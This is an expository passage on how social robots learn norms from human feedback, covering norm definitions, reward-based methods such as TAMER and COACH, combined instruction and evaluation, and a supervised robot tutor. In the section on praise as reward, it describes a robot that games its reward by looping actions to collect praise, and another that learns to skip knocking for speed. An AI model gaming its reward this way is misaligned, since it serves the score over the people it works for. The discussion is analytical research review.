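# Social robots as experiments in how machines learn social norms

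## What is a social norm, and why use robots to study how machines learn one?

A social robot has a physical body and interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or movement. Suppose a hospital uses one to carry medication, and it arrives at a patient's room to find the door open. Driving straight in would be fastest, but the robot could also knock, or announce itself and wait for an answer. An experienced nurse knows, perhaps without ever having been told, which to do and that the right choice may change if the patient is asleep or a doctor is examining her. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots act towards each other, use situations like this to investigate how a machine could learn from people's instructions, ratings, corrections and reactions what they consider appropriate.

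One reason to study how robots learn norms is practical, since robots are moving into health care, education and security work. There is also a scientific reason. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had a model of how people store, recall and learn norms, let alone one that a computer could run. A psychologist can leave such a theory vague for years, but someone programming a robot to stop at a door has to make it precise, because the program must represent the situation, the action and how much it matters to get the action right.

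### The parts of a norm

Malle and colleagues define a social norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. The instruction counts as a norm of a community if enough members follow it and also demand of each other that they follow it. In symbols, a norm N has five parts:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, here the staff and patients of one hospital. C is the context, such as a patient's room during a delivery of medication. A is the action, such as announcing oneself. D_f is the deontic force, or how strongly people demand or forbid the action. P is the prevalence, or how widely members of the community comply. One way to express deontic force is a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for actions people merely permit, to +1 for the strongest prescription (a demand to do something). English has words for points along the scale,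 from "forbidden" to "required", and people largely agree on how to rank them.

A norm differs from a preference in having deontic force. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others get in line to order coffee. A norm differs from a value in being tied to a context. People can live up to ideals such as loyalty and honesty in many ways, whereas a norm specifies an action and where it applies. For example, "announce yourself before going in" specifies what the medication robot should do at the door, while "respect the patient" leaves that open.

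Context is the hardest of the five parts to define. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) found 58 HRI papers that prominently used the term "social context", but only four defined it. Two of those definitions were geometric. One was the positions and velocities of the other agents, and the other was the angle at which two agents approach each other. These definitions may be enough for a robot crossing a lobby, but at the patient's door they would not distinguish a visitor by the bed from a doctor.

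A person draws these distinctions easily, but a machine that only watches struggles to. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, describe a summer beach where many visitors are eating ice cream and many others are queuing to buy one, but only the queuing follows a norm. Counting how many people do each thing gives an estimate of prevalence but little evidence of deontic force, so an observer needs other clues. People queue in much the same way as each other, while they eat ice cream however they like. Queuing takes up each person's time and benefits others, and anyone who cuts in gets scolded. Prohibitions are even harder to learn by watching, because compliance usually leaves nothing to see. A robot could spend a month in a hospital corridor without seeing anyone barge in on a patient, and it could not tell whether people forbid this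 or simply never want to do it.

HRI researchers also disagree about whether punishment belongs in the definition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, treat a norm as a public classification of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, which the community backs with visible sanctions (social responses, such as disapproval, that mark an action as a violation). Malle, Bello and Scheutz had considered that kind of definition and rejected it, because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever needs a reprimand, and it would still be a norm. The disagreement matters for learning. If sanctions are part of what makes something a norm, a learner can look for them, but if they are not, the norms that people follow most consistently may leave the least evidence. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having at least one scripted inhabitant break the norm in every run of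 their simulated community, so that the newcomer has something to learn from. A robot on a hospital ward could not count on seeing a violation.

### What people list and what they recognise

Malle and colleagues ran two studies of the norms that a place brings to people's minds. For the first, they recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw pictures of four scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. They had 60 seconds per scene to type their answers. Some participants typed what one is "supposed to do here", and the others typed what one is "not allowed to do here". They listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms on average, depending on the scene and the question, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. Two assistants then merged different wordings of the same norm, and the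 researchers kept the ten norms of each type that the most people had mentioned for each scene, which left 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions.

Seventy of the prescriptions (87.5%) appeared on the list for only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions (46%). On average, a prohibition appeared in about one other scene, and a prescription in an eighth of one. These percentages depend on which scenes the researchers chose. A library and a beach have little in common, and including a second library would have lowered both figures. The choice of scenes is less able to explain the gap between prescriptions and prohibitions, because both lists came from the same eight pictures.

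In the second study, 100 people looked at four scenes and judged 14 candidate norms for each by pressing a Yes or No key. Half of the norms were ones the first group had listed for that scene, and half came from other scenes. People accepted more than 90% of the scene's own prescriptions and about half of those from other scenes. Average acceptance rates for prohibitions were all between 70% and 82%, whether or not the prohibition belonged to the scene, though the small difference was statistically significant. People also took longer to judge prohibitions. Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any place it enters, because those are what the people there will think of first. However, the pictures were about people in human roles, such as a waitress in a restaurant, and neither study examined whether a patient wants the same things from a robot.

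Prescriptions are hard to write down in advance because nearly every new place needs its own list, and rules also vary with the situation within each place. "Be quiet in a patient's room" needs an exception for when the patient asks the robot a question, and another for when the robot brings medication and ought to announce itself. Malle and colleagues picture the robot's store of norms as a cube, with contexts along one side, actions along another and deontic force along the third. A dozen contexts with four variants each and a repertoire of 100 actions already give 4,800 pairs of context and action. Most of them need no rule, but somebody has to find out which ones do, and check again when the ward's habits change. Learning is attractive because the people on the ward can supply missing rules as situations arise.

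More than half of the prohibitions, by contrast, recurred across scenes, so a designer could write many of them once. Prohibitions are also the norms that a robot would have most trouble learning by observation. This fits the hybrid approach that Malle, Bello and Scheutz had recommended a year earlier, in which designers give the robot a starting set of norms and the robot then revises it through instruction, observation and people's approval or disapproval.

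### Rewards and policies

Much of the work on learning from feedback uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns from the consequences of its actions. The machine registers the state it is in and takes an action. The state changes, and the machine receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely, and the cycle repeats. The reward function is the rule that scores each action or outcome. The policy is the machine's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning is the search for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

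In an invented example of this scheme, the medication robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one point for every second it takes. Knocking and waiting takes two seconds, so a robot that is working correctly will learn to go straight in and save two points. Malle and colleagues call this type of machine "the ultimate rationally selfish agent".

The obvious repair is to charge for the offence. Li and colleagues do this in NormGym, where the newcomer's reward is

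reward = task reward − λω

Here ω is 1 if the community has just sanctioned the newcomer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ at 5, the robot at the door should knock, since knocking loses two points and a sanction loses five. But this assumes that every intrusion draws a complaint. If only one patient in ten complains, barging in loses half a point on average, so barging in again earns the highest reward. The penalty would have to exceed 20 points before knocking became the better choice. NormGym avoids this problem because every violation brings an immediate public sanction, but the task is still hard. Li and colleagues gave large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text) 200 steps in a community with an arbitrary, unstated norm, and then tested what they had learned. The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of the test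 episodes.

Malle and colleagues' deeper objection to rewards is that a single number does not record why it is low. One patient's personal dislike and a hospital-wide rule both show up as lost points, so a learner that sees only the points cannot tell them apart. Scoring outcomes also ignores manner, since a message delivered politely and one delivered bluntly both end in the state "information delivered". Malle and colleagues propose making deontic force the common unit instead of reward. Speed then becomes one more norm, "Be efficient", with a mild force of perhaps 0.3, and the robot looks for the plan that violates the norms least. It is penalized for violations but earns nothing for compliance, because otherwise it could accumulate unlimited reward just for avoiding collisions.

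### From a text game to a robot in the corridor

In the same 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues set out a four-stage plan for building a robot that knows the norms of the community where it will work. Researchers first identify those norms through studies like the two above, training manuals and staff interviews. They then put the norms into a program without a body, which plans actions for given tasks. The third stage is called the Norm-Learning Game. A human teacher from the community gives the program a setting and a task, such as taking medication from the front desk to a patient's room, and corrects the sequence of actions it proposes. The program may have mistaken the context, lacked a norm that applies there, or treated a norm as stronger or weaker than it is. In the last stage, the researchers repeat the cycle under richer conditions, with scene recognition, speech and virtual reality,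 and a physical robot goes to work only once it has proved reliable. As of 2020, the plan had not been fully tested.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz would give a robot its body last because they did not want machines to learn by trial and error among real people what those people will tolerate. They also admitted that a virtual world good enough to learn in may be as hard to build as the norms themselves.

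HRI researchers can run several kinds of experiment, each suited to different questions. With a simulated robot, which exists only on a screen or in software, mistakes do no damage and a researcher can run thousands of trials. *NormAct* (2026) gives a simulated robot an ordinary goal without stating the relevant norm, such as staying out of private rooms or not interrupting a conversation, and scores the goal and the norm separately. A good norm score shows that the robot followed the norm, but not that it learned the norm during the test, because the model controlling it may have already encountered the norm in its training data. To rule this out, Li and colleagues used arbitrary norms. They also added a condition in which the model is told the norm, to distinguish a failure to learn from a failure to comply.

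In video studies, participants watch a film of a robot and judge what they see, which is a good way to find out whether people find a behaviour appropriate. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people react when a robot offers them a gift, lists the advantages of running studies online: it is faster and cheaper, the participants are more varied, and all of them get exactly the same interaction. But a film does not respond to the viewer. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites a finding from developmental psychology that babies interact happily with their mothers over live video but become distressed at a recording, in which the mother's behaviour no longer depends on theirs. Teaching also depends on teacher and learner responding to each other, so researchers can use a film to collect judgements of a robot's behaviour, but not to learn how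 people would go on teaching it.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that is in the room with participants, who believe it acts by itself. This shows how people would treat a robot with abilities that engineers cannot yet make reliable. Only an experiment with an autonomous robot can show that the learning works with real sensors and with people who do not wait their turn. A field study takes the robot to a place where people are busy with other things. Thompson and colleagues count it as an interaction even when someone steps aside for a passing robot without intending to interact with it. Such encounters are hard to stage in a laboratory.

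If the medication robot knocks, it may have learned to do so from people's reactions, it may be following a rule that a programmer wrote, or a student behind a screen may have pressed a button. The patient might be equally pleased in all three cases, so her rating can't show whether the robot learned anything.

### What a body adds, and what it costs

A learning program can receive numerical feedback without a body, and using a robot to collect it is expensive. The main argument for using one is that people behave differently when the robot is in the room. A 2015 survey of 33 experiments, *The benefit of being physically present*, found that robots were more persuasive, and that people saw them more positively, when they shared the user's surroundings than when they appeared on a screen. It also found that people performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. *Responsible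 Personalisation* (2026) reports a review of 65 studies that reached a similar conclusion, along with an experiment in which a physically present robot tutor that adapted to its pupils produced larger learning gains than on-screen or voice-only versions.

The advantage is real but inconsistent across studies. *Responsible Personalisation* also cites work that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart. According to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), the benefit comes more from physical presence than from embodiment, and in one experiment it disappeared or reversed when people could not touch the robot. *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) compared the same robot-arm movements live and on video. How the arm moved affected how lifelike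 and intelligent the robot seemed only when people watched it live, though video viewers could still infer some specific intentions from the timing of a movement.

*Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly testing whether people respond to a robot on video as they would in person. The researchers filmed a four-legged robot that needs a passer-by to press the button for an automatic door. The robot either stops and waits, asks for help aloud, turns its head to the person and then to the door, or both asks and turns its head. Online, 385 people watched all four films, shot from the passer-by's point of view, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the person in the film represented what they would have done. The researchers took this rating as a measure of willingness to help. The robot that only waited scored 3.37, and the robot that spoke and turned its head scored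 4.38. The researchers then staged these two versions at the same door with 26 people, while one researcher steered the robot from a hiding place and another pretended to start it from a laptop. Eleven of 13 people opened the door for the robot that spoke and turned its head, compared with one of 13 for the robot that only waited.

Hauser and colleagues take this as confirmation of the video study, and it does confirm the ranking. But the silent robot's score of 3.37 in the video study is above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many viewers pictured themselves helping it, while almost nobody did at the real door. The two measures differ too much for an exact comparison, and the people at the door were all between 18 and 28. Still, anyone using the films to estimate how often people help a silent robot would have got a misleading answer.

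The live sessions also had problems that a film does not. People walked at different speeds, so the robot sometimes missed the right moment to act, and some participants heard its voice without seeing it turn its head. A study of learning should examine such accidents. In NormGym, a red X that every agent can see appears for one step over anyone who breaks the norm. A robot on a ward gets a frown, which may come two seconds late or be meant for somebody else, and has to work out which of its recent actions, if any, the frown was about. Its mistakes also affect real people. It may wake a patient by entering the wrong room, so it can't safely break a rule a thousand times while learning, as a simulated newcomer can.

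All this makes live experiments slow and small. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) reviewed experiments that used movement techniques from animated film, and found a median of 23 participants in the live studies. The median for video studies was only 30, so apart from one study with 273 people, researchers made little use of the larger samples that video allows. The number of people needed depends on the question. Hauser and colleagues calculated from their online ratings that 22 people would be enough to tell the silent robot from the one that spoke and turned its head, if each person met only one version. They would have needed 6,902 to tell whether a robot that only spoke seemed more socially intelligent than one that only turned its head.

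## How does a robot learn from praise, criticism and instruction?

A robot on a hospital ward might hear "good" or "no, knock first" only a few times a day. A learning method has to turn each remark into a change in behaviour, so its designers must first decide what the remark means. Designers have disagreed mostly about what praise means.

### Praise as a reward to collect

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an early trial with Cobot, a program without a body that ran in LambdaMOO, an online community where people typed to each other in imaginary rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted a typed hug as mild praise and a typed spank as mild punishment. It treated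 this feedback as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, learning separately from each user and combining the results for whoever was in the room.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. User M gave feedback 594 times and strongly preferred roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for M chose roll calls 99% of the time.

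Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' tastes changed and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. One user, M, gave feedback less often even as Cobot learned what M wanted. Average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was therefore misleading here.

A robot that tries to maximise praise can also get it in ways the teacher never intended. If a nurse praises it for knocking, it could get more praise by knocking, backing away and knocking again than by delivering the medication. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call this a positive reward cycle and note that earlier researchers had often encountered it.

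### TAMER: predicting the teacher's rating

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) assumed instead that the teacher has already thought ahead. A nurse who says "good" when the robot knocks has taken into account what will probably happen next, so the robot doesn't need to add up future rewards. It only has to predict how she would rate each available action and choose the one with the highest predicted rating. This removes the incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise.

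In the simplest version, the program describes a situation and an action with a list of numbers, f, called features. They might record whether the door is open, whether the patient is asleep and whether the action is a knock. Each feature has a weight in a second list, w, and the predicted rating is the weighted sum w · f. When the teacher gives a rating h, the program makes two calculations:

error = h − w · f

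w ← w + α × error × f

The step size α sets how much each rating changes the weights. If the trainer's rating is higher than the prediction, TAMER raises the weights of the features that were present, so it predicts a higher rating the next time it meets a similar situation. If h is 0, TAMER skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped giving feedback because she is satisfied.

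Feedback also arrives late. When a robot acts several times a second, TAMER spreads each rating over the robot's recent actions according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one. In one test, Knox and Stone used a window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the feedback. If a patient took two seconds to frown, the action that annoyed her would fall outside this window, and TAMER would apply the frown to a later action.

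In the main tests of *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone had people train programs by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. Nine people taught a program to play the computer game Tetris, and it cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game. The programs used for comparison learned from the game itself, and none cleared more than five lines by then. Some of these eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. The four with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

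These results show that ordinary people can teach a program quickly, but the teachers had a known score to aim for, and the tasks involved no social norms.

### When praise fades

Suppose a teacher rates the robot's first four knocks at a patient's door +1, +1, 0 and 0. She gives the zeros only because she now expects knocking and no longer remarks on it. A simple predictor starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new rating, so its prediction for knocking goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and then 0.19. She has also praised the robot for moving slowly in the corridor. The predictor generalises from this praise and predicts a rating of 0.3 for moving slowly into the room, which the robot has never tried. Because 0.3 is higher than 0.19, the robot goes in without knocking on the fifth delivery.

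TAMER itself would avoid this failure, because it ignores zeros and would leave the prediction at 0.75. But fainter praise can still lower the prediction. If the teacher follows the two +1s with three murmurs of approval worth 0.2 each, the prediction falls to 0.475, 0.34 and 0.27. The robot then stops knocking, even though the teacher praised all five knocks.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same kind of failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was so much weaker than the earlier burst that the predicted rating for staying fell below the predicted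 rating for moving.

### COACH: feedback as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that the fault lay in treating ratings as fixed scores. A teacher may praise an action because it is better than what the robot usually does, and criticise the same action once the robot can do better. The mathematical name for this comparison is the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the robot's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V^π(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows its policy from situation s onward. The advantage is therefore positive when the action is better than the policy's usual behavior, negative when it is worse and zero when it is equally good.

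Suppose going straight in is worth 0 points, knocking without waiting is worth 5, and knocking and waiting for an answer is worth 10. If the robot almost always goes straight in, knocking without waiting has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the robot almost always waits, the same action has an advantage of about −5. A teacher who changes her rating this way is being consistent, but a program designed for fixed scores will treat the change as noise.

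MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on a learner's earlier behaviour. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, rating each step from −50 to +50. The dog's behaviour was scripted. For the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good at the task, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog behaved in the "alright" way. On average, participants rated the first step of the third round +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. That step was identical in all three groups, so its rating depended on what the dog had done before.

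The learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It doesn't predict ratings at all. It uses each one directly to change the probability that the robot will repeat the action:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and f is now the teacher's feedback. π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and the symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability fastest. Praise moves θ in this direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and a zero leaves it where it is.

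The robot at the door again starts with an even chance of knocking or going straight in. With a step size of 1 and a standard formula for turning θ into probabilities, the first +1 raises the chance of knocking from 50% to 62%, and the second raises it to 71%. The two zeros leave it unchanged. A murmur worth 0.2 would raise it to 72%, although the same murmur lowered the rating predictor's estimate.

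The drawback of this protection is that the robot, with a 71% chance of knocking, still goes straight in on 29% of its visits, and it will continue to do so unless somebody reacts. A single −1 for going straight in would raise the chance of knocking to 83%, but COACH learns nothing from a patient who is too polite to complain.

The version for robots also has to deal with timing. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so its program applied feedback to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and gave less weight to actions before that. For ordinary praise and criticism, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds, so an action two seconds before the feedback would get about 6% of the weight of one 0.2 seconds before it. The trainer could also press a +4 button to reward a long sequence of actions, and the weight then took nearly four minutes to halve.

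Using COACH and a games controller, the trainer taught the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following the ball, backing away from it, and going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. The test showed that COACH could work with a real camera and real delays. It did not show that a nurse could use it, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how to give the feedback COACH needs.

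COACH also depends on what kind of feedback the teacher gives. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that if feedback matches the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that it can settle on a poor policy if the teacher rates only the immediate result of an action, or just marks each action right or wrong.

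COACH goes wrong because it leaves out discounting, which means counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the robot can go right for 10 points now, or left for 4 points now and 10 a step later. Going left is better only if a point one step later is worth more than 60% of a point now. COACH treats later points as equal to immediate ones, so it goes left even when going right is better. Shah and colleagues proposed a corrected version, E-COACH, and proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback if the teacher is consistent.

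The dog experiment gives some reason to doubt that people supply exact advantages. A dog that repeats its usual step has neither improved nor got worse, so the advantage of that step is zero. Yet people whose dog had been "alright" all along rated the step −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with an imagined perfect dog.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks, with a first phase of training that needs no human feedback.

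### Adding instruction

A robot that is only criticized has to find the right action for itself. If it hears "bad" after entering a room without knocking, it might next try waiting silently outside or leaving the medication on the floor. The instruction "knock" would make this trial and error unnecessary. Rosen, Hsiung, Chi and Malle found that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally used both evaluation and instruction, and then combined the two in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022).

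Hsiung, Rosen and the same two colleagues explain their method in a short companion report from that year, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. The robot keeps an estimate of the reward that the teacher has in mind, R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) lists the features of a situation s and w is the list of weights to learn. The robot plans as if this estimate were correct, which gives it a probability π(a | s; w) of taking each action a in each situation s.

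When the teacher instructs the robot to take an action a_f, the program changes w so as to increase

log π(a_f | s; w)

When the teacher gives a rating f to an action a that the robot has just taken, the program changes w so as to increase

f × log π(a | s; w)

The two formulas are the same if f is 1 and a is the instructed action. An instruction therefore works like a rating of +1 for an action the robot may not have taken. A rating of −1 makes the action less likely but doesn't specify which action should replace it, and a rating of 0 changes nothing, as in COACH. Because the weights belong to features of places, a lesson can apply in places other than where the teacher gave it. If the robot learns that squares of one colour are forbidden, it can plan a route around all of them.

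Hsiung and colleagues tested this on a grid of 50 squares in five colours, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding squares of the prohibited colours. They used programs as teachers and repeated each test 50 times. Some teachers compared the robot's latest step with ideal behaviour and penalised any immediate violation. A robot that gave enough weight to future rewards learned from these teachers to reach the goal with few violations. When teachers combined instruction with ratings, a larger share of instruction tended to reduce violations, while a larger share of ratings tended to help the robot reach the goal more often. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% ratings seemed the best compromise.

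The method did much worse when a teacher's ratings depended on the robot's current policy and its long-term consequences. Robots that looked far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but hardly ever reached it. This is a problem because the dog experiment suggests that people's ratings also depend on the learner's current behaviour. Hsiung and colleagues hoped that human teachers would do better than their programs, which mixed instruction and evaluation at random, because people choose when to use each, but they left testing this for later.

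In their fuller paper, Rosen and colleagues also let the teacher indicate which rooms were acceptable to enter, instead of correcting each step through them. This feedback on whole rooms made the robot learn faster and perform better, and it is closer to how a hospital would express such a norm.

### A robot tutor under supervision

With TAMER and COACH, the robot gets feedback only after it acts, so other people have to put up with its mistakes. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested a method that lets a teacher stop an action before the robot carries it out. They called the method SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies) and tried it in two primary schools in Plymouth, United Kingdom.

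Children aged 8 to 10 sat across a large touchscreen from a small humanoid robot called Nao and played a game about food webs. Ten animals gradually lost energy, and the child had to keep them alive by moving them to something they could eat. The robot could encourage or congratulate the child, repeat the rules, point out an item, or move an animal. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animals and items. Its program tracked 210 measurements, such as how much energy each animal had and how long ago the child had last touched the screen.

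At first the robot offered no help of its own. A human teacher sat out of the child's view with a tablet and chose actions for it, as in a Wizard of Oz study. With each choice, she also selected the features of the game that were relevant to it. The program stored this as an example with three parts:

(a, s′, r)

Here a is the action, s′ is the state of the features the teacher selected, and r is a reward of +1. Twice a second, the program compared the current state of the game with its stored examples, using only the features recorded in each example. It estimated the reward for every action from the most similar example and could propose the best action on the teacher's tablet. If she cancelled the proposal, the program stored it with a reward of −1. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the action after a short delay.

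SPARC therefore treats the teacher's silence as consent, whereas TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence. The assumption is safer in SPARC than it would be on a ward, because the teacher is watching a screen and knows the robot will act unless she stops it.

Selecting features let the program learn from few examples, because it did not have to judge similarity across all 210 measurements, most of which are irrelevant to any given action. In one session, the program suggested congratulating a child, but the teacher had the robot move the mouse towards some wheat instead. The child tried another animal first, then picked up the mouse and fed it the wheat.

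Senft and colleagues compared three groups of 25 children. In the supervised group, the teacher taught the robot as it went from child to child, for a little over three hours in all. In the autonomous group, the robot then used what it had learned, with nobody approving its actions. In the passive group, the robot gave the initial instructions but no help during the game. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who didn't know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers expected to find, although she later became a co-author.

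The best evidence that the robot learned something is the timing of its actions. The teacher timed each type of action differently. For example, after an animal had eaten, how soon she spoke to the child depended on whether she was congratulating or reminding them. The autonomous robot reproduced the timing of each type of action. Senft and colleagues compared the robot's timing with the teacher's using Bayes factors, which measure how well the data fit a difference relative to no difference. They took values below one third as evidence of no difference, and all five comparisons gave values between 0.13 and 0.21. However, the robot used most types of action at different rates from the teacher.

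Children in both the supervised and autonomous groups discovered more of the correct links between animals and food during the game than children with the passive robot. The animals also survived longer in the supervised group than with the passive robot, but the evidence for the autonomous group was inconclusive.

But the children did not learn more. They took a test before, during and after the game, matching animals to their food. The average gain, as a share of what each child still had to learn, was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. These differences are too small to show that children learned more with any one of the robots.

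The teacher's work did not become measurably lighter either. Senft and colleagues had expected her to accept more suggestions as the robot improved, but the numbers she accepted and rejected stayed roughly constant across the 25 children. She said the job got easier, but she also wrote in her diary that "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even when they were valid. The robot made suggestions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them properly.

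Senft and colleagues also point out that a hand-written program, or even a random one, might have helped the children just as much. This casts more doubt on whether learning made the robot a better tutor than on whether it learned, since a random robot would have been unlikely to match the teacher's timing. The robot learned how one person tutored, and the researchers didn't measure whether other teachers, or the children, considered that behaviour appropriate.

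### Newer methods

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) study how to combine different kinds of feedback in machine learning generally, rather than in social robots. Developers now often collect feedback by showing people two outputs and asking which is better. Metz and colleagues note that human feedback elsewhere is much more varied, and that different types might complement each other or each bring its own biases. If a person teaches a robot tutor through both demonstrations and vetoes, a program that treats the two as interchangeable could inherit the biases of both.

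Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that uses expert demonstrations to work out which actions may be obligatory or permitted in a given situation. Once the program has learned that an action is obligatory, it must take that action, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty in NormGym. This requirement also speeds up learning because it leaves the program far fewer possibilities to explore.

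Treating obligations separately from rewards comes closer to what Malle and colleagues mean by deontic force, but a robot would still have difficulty telling a rule from a habit by watching.

### One person's preference or everybody's rule?

Malle and colleagues object that a low reward doesn't show whether it reflects a personal dislike or a hospital-wide rule. They are right when the robot has only one teacher and learns only from her ratings. If a nurse on each of two wards gives the robot −1 whenever it hums, one because she hates humming and the other because the hospital forbids it, TAMER or COACH would receive the same data on both wards and learn the same behaviour. A better update rule would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

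The difference matters when the person who taught the robot leaves. Cobot tied what it learned to individual users, so its behaviour shifted towards roll calls when User M arrived and back when M left. That is sensible for a word game, but a medication robot built the same way might stop knocking whenever the nurse who taught it went off duty. The robot tutor did the opposite, applying one student's teaching to every child it met. It had no way to detect whether some of her choices were only personal habits.

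Recording who gave each rating would help. If everyone on the ward objects when the robot enters without knocking, but only one nurse objects to its humming, the robot has some reason to treat the two differently. Isbell and colleagues kept such records for 254 users, partly to prevent the most active users from dominating Cobot's behaviour, which is a risk for any robot that averages the feedback it gets.

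Agreement alone still doesn't establish a norm, since everyone on a ward might like the robot to say good morning without thinking it has to. The robot could test this by skipping the greeting. If nobody minds, the greeting was welcome but not required. If the robot enters a room without knocking and even a nurse it hasn't disturbed objects, that is better evidence of a norm. Seeing the same nurse scold a colleague for barging in would be better still. None of the learning rules above uses this kind of evidence.

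A defender of reward functions could reply that the fault lies in the data. If programmers included who is present among the features of a situation, a single reward function could then penalise humming only around one nurse and penalise barging in around everyone. This is a good reply for everyday behaviour, so Malle and colleagues' objection is too strong if they mean that a reward function can never represent the difference.

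Training with penalties works less well when somebody asks for an exception. If a patient tells the robot to come in without knocking, it should probably agree. But it should refuse if she tells it to hand over medication without checking her name. Both omissions might have earned −1 in training. The robot also needs information about who is entitled to waive each requirement, which the size of the penalty doesn't provide.

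Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method. Norms generally require a community to agree, but people often disagree, and they suggest that a robot might ask people to clarify or settle the matter. Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* is similarly cautious and treats people's approval as sparse and imperfect evidence of the norms they hold. Jérémy reviewed the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research.

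A teacher can often show in a few words whether an instruction reflects a community's norm ("We always knock here") or only the speaker's preference ("I'd rather you knocked"). Hsiung and colleagues' method would turn both sentences into the same instructed action, knocking, and lose that distinction.

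## How does a robot learn an explicit rule and where it applies?

A robot that stores what it learns as rules with conditions can keep "We always knock here" distinct from "I'd rather you knocked". It can record the first as "knock at every patient's door" and the second as "knock when this nurse is inside", and someone on the ward could read both rules and delete one. It is hard for the robot to infer the right conditions from a few remarks, and then to recognise when they hold.

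### Whose mug is it?

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns rules about other people's property, and ran it on a robot called Baxter. One of its rules looks like this:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

One rule forbids the robot to throw away anything that belongs to any owner. Replacing "any owner" with a name would limit the rule to that person's things. All the rules are prohibitions, and the robot may do anything they don't forbid. Of the five parts in Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm, these rules record the action and the context, but not how strongly people demand compliance or which community demands it.

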